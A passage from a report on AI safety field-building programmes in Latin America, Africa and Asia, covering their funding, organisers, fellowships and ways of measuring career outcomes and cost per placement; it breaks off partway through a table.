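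BAISH also benefits from staff the University of Buenos Aires already employs. Sergio Abriola's *Fundamentos modernos de Artificial General Intelligence Safety* (2024) is the syllabus of a mostly theoretical university course on advanced AI, which covers how AI systems form goals and the difference between goals pursued for their own sake and goals that are only means to an end. Abriola has an academic post in the computing department, so he can go on teaching the subject after a foreign grant ends. AISAR's supervisors are university researchers too. BAISH lists another organisation at the university, FAIR (Frontier Artificial Intelligence Research), that works on alignment and evaluations. The 2026 map's claim that Latin America has no university-based technical safety lab therefore looks slightly too strong, though FAIR may still be far from a lab with permanent posts and its own computing.

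Some participants become organisers. Eitan Sprejer, one of BAISH's two leaders, has a physics degree from the university and did research through AISAR, according to BAISH's *Our Team*. It is easier for participants to become organisers when they live in the same city for years than when they meet at a camp and then scatter across a country as large as Brazil.

Timing is an alternative explanation. BAISH started in 2024, after the FTX crisis, when far more students had heard of AI safety. BAISH is also still young. Condor began in about 2022 and was running camps in late 2024, when it was about as old as BAISH is now. At that point Condor might have seemed more secure than BAISH, since it had larger grants.

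BAISH relies on sixteen volunteers with limited hours to run it, a weakness that may also have hurt Condor. Its existing grants cannot pay salaries, and the directors have donated their own money to pay a part-time operations lead and some community managers. BAISH is asking donors for $27,000, which would pay for one and a half full-time posts for six months at $3,000 a month, or $45,000 for two and a half. It thinks the most likely cause of failure would be not finding the right people. Salaries would reduce the hub's reliance on volunteers, but it would then depend more on having a grant renewed every six months.

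A successful programme also loses people. BAISH says it has been instrumental in placing five members, including directors, in full-time AI safety jobs, and has helped 20 get into outside fellowships and training programmes. These are good results for the members, but the people best able to run the Tuesday workshop are also the most likely to be hired by an organisation abroad.

People from the closed programmes helped launch LANAIS, the regional network. Its founders modelled it on a similar European network because they thought local efforts were often isolated, short of money or cut off from the rest of the field. Avalos announced it with co-authors who included Gelves, also from Carreras con Impacto, and Juan Belieni, one of the seven FGV students at Condor Camp. Two other co-authors, Angel Tenorio and Max Pinelo, later helped run the Mexican hackathon sites. A network like this costs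 little and can survive the closure of any one member. It helps most with things that can be done remotely, such as finding a Spanish-speaking mentor in another country, and LANAIS keeps a directory of experts for this purpose. It cannot replace a local organiser, and its founders also have their own groups to run.

### One main funder

The map gives a very rough estimate of $800,000 for Coefficient Giving's funding to build AI safety capacity in Latin America. The published grants total $1,609,817, about twice as much. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) lists a first award of $301,197 to the camp, which received another $652,465 from Open Philanthropy for 2024. These two grants alone exceed the estimate. The ITAM fellowship received $390,155 and AISAR received $77,000. Open Philanthropy's *Carreras con Impacto mentorship program and online courses* lists $189,000 for Carreras con Impacto.

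A broader definition could include the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a research organisation in Spain that also works on Latin America. It received $110,000 for policy work in the EU and Latin America, according to Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI policy work*, and $212,510 for a website about AI risks, according to Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* (2024). Including both grants would raise the total to about $1.93 million, but much of that work was not for the region. A narrower definition could exclude the ITAM fellowship, which admitted people from everywhere, and would still leave $1.22 million. The map's estimate is closest to the published total without the Condor grants, $656,155, so those grants may simply have been overlooked.

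About 83% of the $1.6 million went to the two programmes that have closed, and about 5% went to AISAR. A shortage of money therefore cannot fully explain why Latin America has so few lasting institutions. The large grants mostly paid for temporary gatherings, while the hub that has lasted grew on small grants. However, nobody knew in 2023 which kind of programme would work, and the camps may have found people who would otherwise never have entered the field.

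BAISH lists four sources of support: $12,500 from Coefficient Giving, $15,000 from BlueDot Impact, $6,000 from Kairos and $27,000 from grantmaking.ai. The $27,000 equals the smaller sum that BAISH is asking for, so it may be a response to that request. More than four fifths of the other $33,500 came from Coefficient Giving and BlueDot, and BlueDot has a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). If Coefficient Giving lost interest in training people, BAISH might lose several of its sources within a year or two.

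For example, the FTX collapse led to the cancellation of outreach across Latin America's EA community, according to the map. Even a short funding gap can do lasting damage when the organiser is a 24-year-old who helps pay the family's rent and cannot wait five months for a decision. At BAISH's planned salary, a reserve of $18,000 would pay one organiser for six months. A funder could provide that at small cost, but only if its rules allow a programme to spend the money on pay.

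The dependence also affects how local institutions see the field. The map's author thinks universities are reasonably wary of appearing to serve somebody else's agenda when American EA money pays for almost every safety programme. FGV, a university in Rio de Janeiro, has taken part in the field while questioning where the field's priorities come from. It sent students to Condor Camp, and its *AI Safety from the Global Majority* invited people to a day of workshops that would challenge "Western-centric assumptions".

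The doubts have some basis. Nearly all the training grants come from a funding area called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, so someone who wanted to train students to audit welfare software would have to apply elsewhere. But the funder does not seem to choose each project. University researchers supervise AISAR's scholars, and applicants to the Bogotá hackathon proposed their own problems. Local funders would also attach conditions to their grants.

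National science councils are the obvious alternative, though those in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund AI research in general and have no identifiable budget for safety. A lecturer could still apply to one for a project that also counts as ordinary computer science, such as a test, like the Goiás team's MiJaBench, of whether models refuse harmful requests in Portuguese. A council grant would take longer to get than a BlueDot grant, but it might persuade a sceptical dean who would not be persuaded by money from California.

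### AI agents and the cost of organising

Gelves, a political scientist with a full-time job, began organising the Bogotá hub six weeks before it opened. AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, did much of the preparation. Claude Code rebuilt the group's website in Spanish and English, and Codex found WhatsApp groups for Colombian programmers and drafted messages to them. Gelves used a third tool to research possible judges and speakers, and sent automated personal emails to about 50 professors. Together with posts on LinkedIn, this outreach brought more than 3,000 people to the website and helped attract 179 applications. About $180 of LinkedIn advertising brought in one application.

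The AI tools cost $329, a tenth of the budget, while food cost almost five times as much. BAISH plans to pay an organiser $3,000 a month, or about $19 an hour, so the tools were worth their cost if they saved 18 hours of work. They very likely did, since a bilingual website alone could take a beginner longer than that. Without the tools, a volunteer with a job might not have managed the event.

The official cost of $104 per participant leaves out the most expensive part, Gelves's time. If Gelves worked 20 hours a week for those six weeks, that time would be worth $2,250 at the same rate and would raise the cost to about $172 per participant. Apart Research also paid centrally for the prizes, the judging and the platform.

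AI helped much less during the weekend. Gelves let a volunteer open the event without checking the material first, and the volunteer's AI-generated talk on governance failed to engage the audience. So did the recorded introduction to technical safety that followed. Gelves thinks the two sessions may have lowered attendance for the rest of the weekend. The internet was also unreliable, participants had to pay for their own computing, and the last day fell on a national election. Nobody had published a list of participants in advance, which made it harder to form teams, and one strong participant reportedly left partly for that reason.

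Easy outreach also fits poorly with the Brazilian organiser's advice not to advertise widely at first. In 2023, lack of time limited how many people a beginner could contact. An organiser with AI agents can now write to every computer science professor in a country before anyone experienced has looked at the plan. Fifty emails to professors in Bogotá probably did no harm. If five groups a year did the same, many professors would stop reading the emails, and a careless message could make the bad first impression that the advice was meant to prevent. It would be safer to let the agents find the names and have a person write to the ten who matter most.

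After the event, 14 of the 16 participants who answered a survey said they were trying to move into AI safety. Gelves has since spoken with participants individually, posted opportunities every day and organised a picnic, all on evenings and weekends. AI agents can find the opportunities, but a participant who is unsure whether to leave a job will probably want to talk to someone who knows them. Gelves considers organisers' time, rather than talent or money, the main limit on the group's work and is looking for funding to do it full-time. At BAISH's rate, six months of full-time work would cost $18,000, the same as five more weekends like the first.

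## Building local groups in Africa and Asia

African organisers get money from foreign governments, which Latin American organisers mostly do not. Canada and Britain pay for a research hub in Cape Town, and Britain's AI Security Institute has given a grant to a nonprofit there. Open Philanthropy gave money to Kenya's best-known programme, as it did to the Latin American camps and fellowships. Groups in Nigeria have hardly any money.

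The table draws on ILINA's 2024 call for applications, an Open Philanthropy grant page, a programme page from the University of Cape Town (UCT) AI Initiative, and ASH Nigeria. It also uses *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors choose charitable projects to support.

| Organisation | Whom it trains | Main activities | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
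| ILINA Program, Nairobi | African undergraduates and recent graduates | Seminar, then a mentored project | Open Philanthropy ($294,000) |
| AI Safety South Africa, Cape Town | Beginners, and early-career researchers from any country | Introductory courses, research fellowship | UK AI Security Institute ($134,000), Open Philanthropy ($117,000), several foundations |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, Cape Town | Postgraduates, officials and community groups | University courses, research on harms | Canadian and British governments |
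| ASH Nigeria | Students and early-career professionals | Online course, student-led university groups | Seeking money for its first year |

### ILINA and AI Safety South Africa

Cecil Abungu, a PhD student at Cambridge, founded ILINA. Its 2024 programme began with a 12-week seminar that people could attend in Nairobi or online from elsewhere in Africa. Fellows then worked on a research project for at least 20 hours a week from September to November and received $3,500. For fellows who worked the minimum hours for 12 weeks, this came to about $15 an hour, twice the rate at AISAR in Buenos Aires.

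ILINA has since narrowed its subject. Open Philanthropy's grant was for a fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism, the view that people alive today should give great weight to the distant future. The 2024 programme still included animal welfare and pandemics. By 2026, the call for the *Junior Research Fellowship* offered a governance track and a technical track, both on AI and global catastrophic risks. The first topic in *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* is African AI policymaking, such as how to turn the results of model tests into recommendations for African governments.

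According to Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, ILINA also wants to pay its fellows $12,000 each to match similar fellowships elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's $294,000 would cover 84 stipends at the old rate but 24 at the new one, before any other costs. The higher stipend would make it easier for a law graduate in Nairobi to turn down a job at a firm. Alumni have gone on to the GovAI fellowship and to the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, and ILINA reports that some work at leading AI governance organisations. It does not give numbers, and the placements it names are mostly in governance, not technical research.

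AI Safety South Africa does more technical work. It has run two introductory courses with more than 100 participants each and reports helping at least ten people decide to move their careers into AI safety. They include a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, a MATS fellow and authors of papers at major AI conferences. Even if all ten took the courses, they would make up less than 5% of the participants.

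Its largest programme so far is the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with each other and with people. More than 1,000 people applied and ten got places, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The acceptance rate was about 1%, compared with 5.7% at MATS in summer 2026. This doesn't show that the fellowship's standard was higher, because many applicants may have had little experience.

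The ten fellows came from eight countries: South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. At most four fellows were from Africa, since six of the countries are elsewhere. The organisers intended this mixture, because they wanted both to give African researchers a way into the field and to make Cape Town a cheaper alternative to London and Berkeley for people with visa problems. A Sudanese researcher, for example, could attend this fellowship but not MATS in Berkeley.

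The Cape Town fellowship cost about $20,500 per person, including accommodation, meals, travel and staff. MATS pays $19,200 in stipend alone for a similar period. In Cape Town, 46% of the money went on stipends and 2%, or $410 per fellow, on computing. Another 8%, or $1,640 per fellow, went on a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and accounts for a project's money.

Fellows worked on general problems with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built a tool to test whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent it faithfully in a discussion. Another fellow built a benchmark to test whether an agent correctly decides when to share private information with other agents. The fellows also met local researchers. Stellenbosch University's Policy Innovation Lab describes a workshop at the university in March where they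 heard from Gray Manicom, who uses interpretability to study how to adapt models to African settings.

### The hub at the University of Cape Town

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened in September 2025. The University of Cape Town runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office fund the hub, and they already supported a network of AI labs at African public universities. According to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*, the hub is the twelfth lab in the network and the first to specialise in policy and governance.

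The hub defines AI safety differently from most programmes in the talent pipeline. Its co-leader, the mathematician Jonathan Shock, considers existential risk important but thinks researchers have neglected the effects of AI on peace and security in Africa. According to *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025), Shock wants urgent research on election disinformation, surveillance and job losses. One of the hub's first projects brings community organisations together to record how AI harms women and girls, for example through fake sexual images.

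The hub also plans technical work. The UK Government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* mentions tools for detecting risks in several African languages. The university also plans an honours-level course in technical AI safety in its mathematics department. In South Africa, honours is a one-year degree that students take after a bachelor's. The hub's research programme has room for 15 honours students, four master's students and one PhD student. A student could therefore study AI safety as part of a recognised degree, which Trang could not do in Da Nang.

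UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* sets modest targets of at least six publications, training for at least 20 researchers from seven countries, and influence on policy in two African countries. The hub has been open for little more than a year, so it is too early to expect it to have met them all. By August 2026, it had taken applications for a master's fellowship in AI governance and in mapping the harms AI causes. The African Compute Initiative, an associated project to expand access to GPUs, held its first workshop in June.

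Government money has let the hub create university places without relying on EA donors, but that money may not last. Britain decided in 2025 to cut its aid budget from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027, and the hub's plan covers only three years. A student who starts a PhD in the second year may still be working on it when the funding ends.

### Volunteer groups in Nigeria and Zambia

Nigeria has at least two national groups with similar names. Manifund's *AI Safety Nigeria* describes a nonprofit that runs reading groups, fellowships, boot camps and national summits, and advises policymakers. ASH Nigeria, which offers the free four-week careers course, is setting up student-led groups at universities. It plans four to six in its first year, each with regular meetings and its own version of the course.

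ASH Nigeria coaches participants individually on applications to fellowships abroad. It also hopes to bring ARENA and ML4Good bootcamps to Nigeria. While the US entry ban keeps Nigerians from attending fellowships in Berkeley, local bootcamps would help more people than coaching alone. But ASH Nigeria would have to raise money for the teachers' flights and fees while still seeking funds for its own running costs.

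An organiser in Ibadan who also builds language tools for Yoruba, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin estimates that about ten people at most do AI safety work in Africa. Most of them do it alongside other jobs. The estimate looks too low, at least under a broad definition, since one African policy paper in 2025 had 25 authors, most at African institutions. When a reader suggested several people to contact, the organiser had not heard of one of their organisations and concluded that much of the work was hard to see from outside. A shared list of organisers would take little effort and might prevent two groups from writing the same course.

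Newer groups often have a website before they have much to offer. AI Safety Zambia, founded in 2026, lists openings for model testers, researchers and policy experts as "coming soon". Someone in Lusaka who wants to start now would do better to join an online course from BlueDot Impact and ask the Zambian organisers for a study partner.

### Training for the global field or for African governments

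African programmes prepare people for two kinds of work. AI Safety South Africa mostly trains researchers who could work for a lab or nonprofit anywhere. The hub in Cape Town mainly builds expertise that African governments can use, and ILINA does some of both. Most jobs in the global technical field are in countries that African researchers struggle to enter. Advising a government at home requires no visa and makes good use of local knowledge, but few governments have created such posts.

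Two proposals from 2025 would create local groups. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, May 2025) recommends that the Africa AI Council, a body set up by an alliance of 40 African countries, gather existing experts into a temporary working group. The group would agree on a regional position and represent Africa at international meetings. A permanent task force would then check whether AI systems in use meet safety standards and study how AI risks might appear in particular African countries.

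The case for a regional body is that expertise is scarce and time is short. Recent plans for national AI governance run over 12 to 24 months or longer, and a country with two qualified people would struggle to staff an office. Several governments could get advice sooner by pooling their experts. The authors suggest building on existing organisations, including ILINA, which Abungu runs. But the council's main aim is economic growth, and they expect it to avoid positions that favour heavy regulation. It might therefore be slow to fund a team whose job includes finding problems with new products.

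In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (August 2025), Segun, Adams and colleagues proposed a permanent African AI Safety Institute to test locally developed models, study risks and advise on policy. They also proposed an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages. In addition, they called for a policy approach based on human rights, public education about AI and a yearly African Union forum for at least ten years. Wiaterek and Abungu are among the 25 authors, so the two papers are not independent endorsements of a new institution.

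Wiaterek and colleagues write that Africa is excluded from the international network of AI safety institutes, but Segun and colleagues count Kenya as a member and report that its technology envoy attended the network's launch in 2024. Kenya also took part, as an AI Safety Institute, in a joint test of AI agents, though Segun and colleagues found no dedicated institute anywhere on the continent. Kenya seems to belong to the network without having an organisation at home that could employ many researchers.

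### What the 26.8% figure measures

Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of the 41 African states measured (26.8%) showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covered 19 areas of policy in 138 countries. In each area, researchers looked for evidence of government frameworks such as laws and strategies, government actions, and work by others such as universities and charities.

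A country counted towards the 26.8% if there was evidence of any one of these, so a charity's project could be enough. Only Kenya had all three. The Kenyan framework the paper describes is a section of a digital plan that calls for a future AI strategy and more research on making AI systems reliable. Researchers found no evidence of local efforts in the 30 countries not counted, though some may have existed.

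The evidence dates from November 2021 to November 2023, so it leaves out the African Union's AI strategy and South Africa's draft policy framework, both from 2024, and the hub in Cape Town. It also leaves out 13 of Africa's 54 countries. If none of those had any activity, the share would fall to about 20%.

The index did not count jobs, and a country could qualify with a strategy that employed nobody, so the 26.8% is little direct evidence of whether a graduate could find a job at home. Even if each of the 11 countries had a safety unit with three staff, the continent would have only 33 posts, compared with the 126 offers that MATS alone made for summer 2026.

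A second edition came out in July 2026, with evidence up to September 2025. It uses a different method, so it does not update the 26.8%. The 39 African countries it covers averaged 22 out of 100, compared with 35 worldwide, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) lists five African countries that had recently adopted measures on AI safety: Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria.

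These scores are a poor guide to where the research jobs are. The index mainly measures policies that protect people's rights, which a government can adopt without hiring anyone who can test a model. Nigeria scored 45.9, slightly above Singapore at 45.2, although Singapore has a state-backed safety institute and Nigeria's safety groups are looking for funding. South Africa has the strongest AI safety programmes on the continent but is not among the six African countries that scored above the world average.

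The second edition suggests where posts might appear. Le360 reports that many African administrations lack specialists who can assess AI systems and check whether they follow the rules. African governments have implemented about two thirds of their AI policies on labour and skills, compared with a fifth of those on ethics and sustainability, so an organiser may find it easier to get a ministry to pay for training than for a new safety office. The Global Center on AI Governance would benefit from either, since it produces the index, led the work on the African agenda, co-leads the hub and runs courses.

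Skill in evaluating models is useful for both kinds of work. Someone who can test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Kiswahili could work for a company in California, a regional task force or a ministry in Nairobi. Foreign governments can also pay for such work to be done locally. The UK AI Security Institute is funding AI Safety South Africa with $134,000 for technical research in Cape Town on how to evaluate models. Programmes that teach only theory or only policy give their graduates fewer of these options.

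Even skilled evaluators need computing power. Segun and colleagues cite an estimate that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and warn that this makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated tests of the most advanced models. They want the proposed institute to secure computing power for these tests. Without it, the staff might be limited to small models and whatever tests the developers allow.

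### Programmes in India and Southeast Asia

Brian, who had once hesitated to recommend AI safety careers to Filipinos, co-founded WhiteBox Research in Manila in 2023. The following year, WhiteBox began a free, part-time interpretability fellowship, mainly for students and recent graduates. Participants learned the basic methods through exercises, then did a research project. Interpretability suits a programme with little money because the first experiments are cheap. WhiteBox got its early funding from EA sources, including the Long-Term Future Fund.

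Impact Academy, a nonprofit that recruits in India and elsewhere, announced its Global AI Safety Fellowship in late 2024. The fellowship was for people with strong technical skills, not beginners. It offered placements of up to six months at established organisations, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. This gives participants a mentor and a well-known referee, but it works only for people who are nearly ready for a research job, and those placed abroad still face visa problems. Axiom Futures' course for Indian students and young professionals starts at an earlier stage.

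AI Safety Asia works mainly with officials and policy researchers. Its approach is closer to the Cape Town hub's than to WhiteBox's. Someone who wants to learn to run experiments will probably get more from a technical course.

Universities give India an advantage. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras has a Centre for Responsible AI, led by the computer scientist B. Ravindran, whose staff can supervise students for years. The centre belongs to the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which 15 organisations from Africa, India, Latin America and elsewhere launched in February 2026 during an AI summit hosted by India's government. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026), the network's members work together to assess AI harms. But "trustworthy AI" is a broad label, so a student interested in deceptive models should ask whether anyone at a member organisation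 studies them.

Officials from Africa and Asia also have a network, which includes India, Indonesia and five African countries and has support from Germany's development agency. Its members held a closed meeting on AI infrastructure, regulation and safety at the same summit. The network could help an Indonesian ministry learn from Kenya's experience, but it doesn't give Indonesian graduates anywhere to apply, so for now their options are much the same as Trang's.

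### Singapore as a nearby hub

People in Southeast Asia can reach Singapore, an AI safety hub, without a long flight. Its government designated a centre at Nanyang Technological University as the national AI safety institute in 2024. The ICLR conference was held in the city in April 2025, and the nonprofit Singapore AI Safety Hub runs a shared workspace and events. Singapore is one hour ahead of Vietnam, so a supervisor there could also talk to Trang during her evening.

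Vietnamese, Filipino and Indonesian citizens can visit Singapore for up to 30 days without a visa. If Trang flew there for a weekend workshop, she might spend $200 on flights and $240 on three nights in a cheap hotel. That $440 is 63% of her monthly salary, so she would still need a grant, but she wouldn't have to resign or persuade a consular officer that she would go home. Indians need a visa for Singapore, so the city is less convenient for the region's largest group of programmers.

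Staying in Singapore to work is much harder. Since 2025, most foreign professionals have needed a salary of at least S$5,600 a month to get an Employment Pass, the standard work permit for graduates. That is about US$4,300, or six times what Trang earns. A university or a large company can pay this, but a small nonprofit might not be able to afford it for a junior researcher. Singapore is therefore most useful to its neighbours as a place to meet people, and a programme in Manila or Hanoi could plan a few days there between longer periods of remote work.

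Cape Town could play a similar part for southern Africa, since people in Harare or Gaborone can get there far more easily than to London. It is much less convenient for West Africa. A flight from Lagos takes most of a day with a connection, and Nigerians need a visa.

### What organisers can and cannot copy

A programme is much easier to start where participants read English well. Organisers in Nairobi, Lagos, Manila and Bangalore can use BlueDot's readings as they are. In Vietnam or Indonesia, organisers have to either translate them or exclude the many good programmers who don't read English well. Translation is now cheap, but a participant who learned the subject in Indonesian will still need English to talk to most mentors.

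The size of the local software industry affects whom a programme should recruit. India has more than five million technology workers, so an organiser in Bangalore can look for experienced engineers and help them change fields. Kenya's outsourcing association counts almost two million digital workers, a figure that Segun and colleagues cite, but many of them answer customers' calls or do routine online tasks, and their jobs are among those AI is most likely to replace. A programme in Nairobi may find more suitable people among recent graduates, as ILINA does. Otherwise, it would have to include a year of programming and mathematics.

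Organisers can do more with small grants where universities have researchers who can supervise safety projects. In Cape Town, Shock advises the fellowship and co-leads the hub, so a student can go from a course to a degree while working with some of the same people. ASH Nigeria's university groups rely on student leaders, who leave when they graduate. Its organisers could look for one lecturer at each university willing to supervise two final-year projects a year. That would do more to keep the groups going than another set of online talks would.

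Government interest helps a technical programme only when it comes with funding or jobs. Vietnam's AI law, passed in December 2025, may eventually require people who can test AI systems, but officials might fill those posts with existing staff. Organisers should therefore ask a ministry which roles it plans to hire for before they design a course around the law.

### Why new money goes to familiar institutions

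An essay on the expected growth in AI safety funding argues that most of the new money will go to organisations with established reputations and people who already know the funders. It estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate grants in the field. Someone in Lagos or Jakarta may draft policy and teach courses unpaid but have no publications or well-known employer to show an evaluator. The essay has no data on rejected applications, so it is hard to tell how often good proposals fail for this reason.

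The African record partly supports the complaint. Abungu studies at Cambridge, and the hub is at one of Africa's leading universities. The Canadian and British agencies had already funded two large projects of the Global Center on AI Governance before the hub, so the pattern is not limited to EA donors. The Nigerian groups have no comparable connections and little money, but they are also newer. By 2024 ILINA had run its programme for two years and had alumni in other fellowships, while ASH Nigeria began only in 2025.

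Funders have practical reasons to prefer people they know. An evaluator in San Francisco cannot easily visit a reading group in Ibadan, but can get a reference from a trusted colleague in ten minutes. When ILINA asked for its higher stipends on Manifund, one supporter described the decision as "betting on the founder", because they knew Abungu's work and trusted him to do more good than harm. That is sensible if founders matter more than plans in a young organisation, but an equally good founder whom nobody on the site has met will find it harder to raise the same money.

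Vetting applicants is also expensive relative to the size of a small grant. If an evaluator who costs $75 an hour spends 16 hours on each new applicant, the $1,200 cost is 24% of a $5,000 grant but 0.6% of a $200,000 one. Sending money abroad adds legal work. ILINA and AI Safety South Africa both use American fiscal sponsors to handle this work, but a new group may not know that it needs one.

Some funders do support programmes in unfamiliar places. In a call for proposals, Open Philanthropy invited programmes for people at any career stage and gave Condor Camp in Brazil as an example of what it had supported. The essay calls on funders to go further by sending people to find promising organisers and by judging their work directly instead of relying on credentials.

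A funder could support local groups in stages. It might give a Nigerian group $2,000 to run one university course for a term, then read five of the participants' projects and speak to two of them before deciding on a larger grant. Vetting the group for the first grant could take an hour, because little money would be at risk. Doing this with 20 groups would cost $40,000, about the same as two places on the Cape Town fellowship, and the funder would know the work of 20 organisers when it next had a large grant to make.

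## Judging whether a programme works

A funder who gives 20 new groups $2,000 each will want to know a year later which of them changed anyone's career. Programmes can report many kinds of result, from how much participants enjoyed a course to where they work two years later. Later results are better evidence but take longer to collect. Even a good job after two years doesn't show what the person would have done without the programme.

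### From satisfaction scores to paid posts

Satisfaction is the easiest result to measure, usually with a form on the last day. A low score is a useful warning about the teaching or the timetable, but satisfaction is weak evidence that a programme affects careers, since participants can love it and then go back to their old plans.

Stated intentions at least concern the future, but they don't commit participants to act, and participants may want to please the organisers who ask. Most respondents to the Bogotá hackathon's survey said they were trying to move into AI safety, but some may have been trying before they came.

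Applications take effort (22 hours for one MATS applicant), so they are better evidence that someone is serious. Organisers can still raise the number by urging everyone to apply. An acceptance requires someone outside the programme to judge the applicant. impactRIO, the student group in Rio de Janeiro, published both numbers, reporting that five of 11 applicants got into Condor Camp and three of eight got into ML4Good. Counts like these let readers see how few people are involved. However, these places were for further training, not jobs.

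*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that 139 of the more than 600 fellowship alumni it covered had done at least one other fellowship. If every programme counts the person's eventual job as its own result, the same job appears in two or three impact reports.

Anyone can check a programme's publications, but they take time to appear. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 26 of 42 fellows in an earlier cohort had published something since the programme, compared with 12 of 87 in the most recent cohort. The earlier fellows had had about two years to publish and the recent ones about six months. A funder who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that MATS had become much worse, and could misjudge a new programme in Lagos that reports early.

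Whether participants hold a paid post a year or more later is the measure closest to what most programmes aim for. The result depends heavily on what counts as working in AI safety. Within five months of one 2024 programme, MATS found that 61% of its scholars were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% were at technical safety organisations. A third were doing independent research, which can be funded by a grant or by savings, and 17% had not found a job. A researcher in Nairobi who is living on savings may have returned to a job at a bank by the following year.

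### The Condor Camp in South Africa

In November 2024, Condor ran a week-long camp in South Africa for 24 participants. Medina, its director, reported most of the results as percentages. The table converts these to numbers of participants and adds a 95% interval, the range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with the results from so small a group.

| Reported result | Share | People out of 24 | 95% interval |
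|---|---|---|---|
| Applied to entry-level positions | 33% | 8 | 18% to 53% |
| Reached later stages of selection | 8% | 2 | 2% to 26% |
| Were building local AI safety groups | 25% | 6 | 12% to 45% |
| Worked on evaluations for the UK AI Security Institute | 8% | 2 | 2% to 26% |

All eight applicants passed the first screening for the positions, which included fellowships at Anthropic and Impact Academy. The 8% who went further are almost certainly two of the 24, since even one of the eight applicants would be 12.5%. The figure of six people building groups matches the rest of the report, in which four participants founded a university group at Witwatersrand and two founded one at Stellenbosch.

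A camp with two successes among 24 people could have a usual success rate anywhere from one in fifty to one in four. If another camp of the same size had five successes, a funder could not tell whether it was better or luckier. This range accounts only for luck, not for the possibility that the two people would have applied and done just as well without the camp.

Condor Camp's survey results imply different numbers of respondents. It reports that "15 participants (60%)" saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier at the start, which implies 25 respondents, one more than the number of participants. A volunteer may have filled in the form, or someone may have left early. Another result, seven people making up 38.89%, implies 18 respondents. An average rating of 4.71 out of 5 can't come from 18 whole-number scores, so the number of answers must have varied between questions. These are small problems,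 and Condor could have avoided them by giving the number of respondents beside each percentage.

By the end of the camp, the number of participants worried about their knowledge had fallen from 15 to eight. Fewer were worried about networking (nine, down from 11) or uncertain about career paths (eight, down from 11). The number worried about funding doubled from five to ten. That may be a good sign, since they had presumably learned how few paid places there are. If funders rewarded programmes for reducing worries, organisers would have a reason not to tell participants how scarce those places are.

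Condor followed its Brazilian participants for longer. It contacted students from one camp after six months and from an earlier camp after a year, and 70% replied. It reports that 4% were in AI safety positions, 23% had engaged in AI safety research, 25% were working on community building and 32% had shifted towards AI safety careers. "Positions" is used broadly, as one of the two examples is a SPAR fellow, usually a part-time mentee. Two students wrote a handbook on interpretability and started a class on it at FGV. Condor also asked the latest group how likely they would have been to achieve similar outcomes without the camp, and 82% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

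### People who do not reply

Condor's 70% response rate is good for this field, but the missing 30% could change the result considerably. If the 32% who shifted towards AI safety is a share of those who replied, the true figure could be anywhere from 22%, if no non-respondents shifted, to 52%, if they all did. It is probably nearer 22%, because people who went into other fields, such as banking, have less reason to answer a survey about AI safety.

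Generation, a nonprofit that trains people for jobs in 17 countries, used to leave graduates out of its employment rate once it lost touch with them. It now uses their last known status. Generation's *Why Our Job Placement Numbers Just Went Down a Bit* reports that this change lowered the 180-day employment rate from about 81% to 77%. One of Generation's country teams raised the response rate for a two-year survey from 30% to 70% by sending a personal appeal, moving to WhatsApp, shortening the survey and phoning people who had not answered. Follow-up costs Generation less than 1% of what it spends on each learner.

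Missing replies made a much bigger difference at AI Safety Camp, which puts people into project teams for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, whose directors are former participants. Of about 249 participants, 24 answered the survey. Four of them, or 17%, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the rate among all participants would be 1.6%.

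Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, therefore looked up 101 participants online instead of relying on their answers. They found 21 who had published on AI for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp projects. Eight of those had little earlier experience and had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. They estimated that 5 to 10% of participants became researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. A programme in an LMIC could use the same method, but it would miss people whose work leaves no trace online, such as someone who tests software for a ministry in Lusaka.

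### Cost per person placed

The simplest way to estimate cost per placement is to divide a programme's total cost by the number of people it placed. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* gives both figures. The course had 342 students at about £440 each, or £150,480 in total. In early 2024, BlueDot found 123 of them working roughly full-time on AI safety, but 18 were already doing so when they applied.

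| Whom to count | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone now in AI safety | 123 | £1,223 |
| Those who entered after applying | 105 | £1,433 |
| Half of those, if the rest would have entered anyway | 52.5 | £2,866 |
| Those BlueDot thinks it brought in | 20 | £7,524 |

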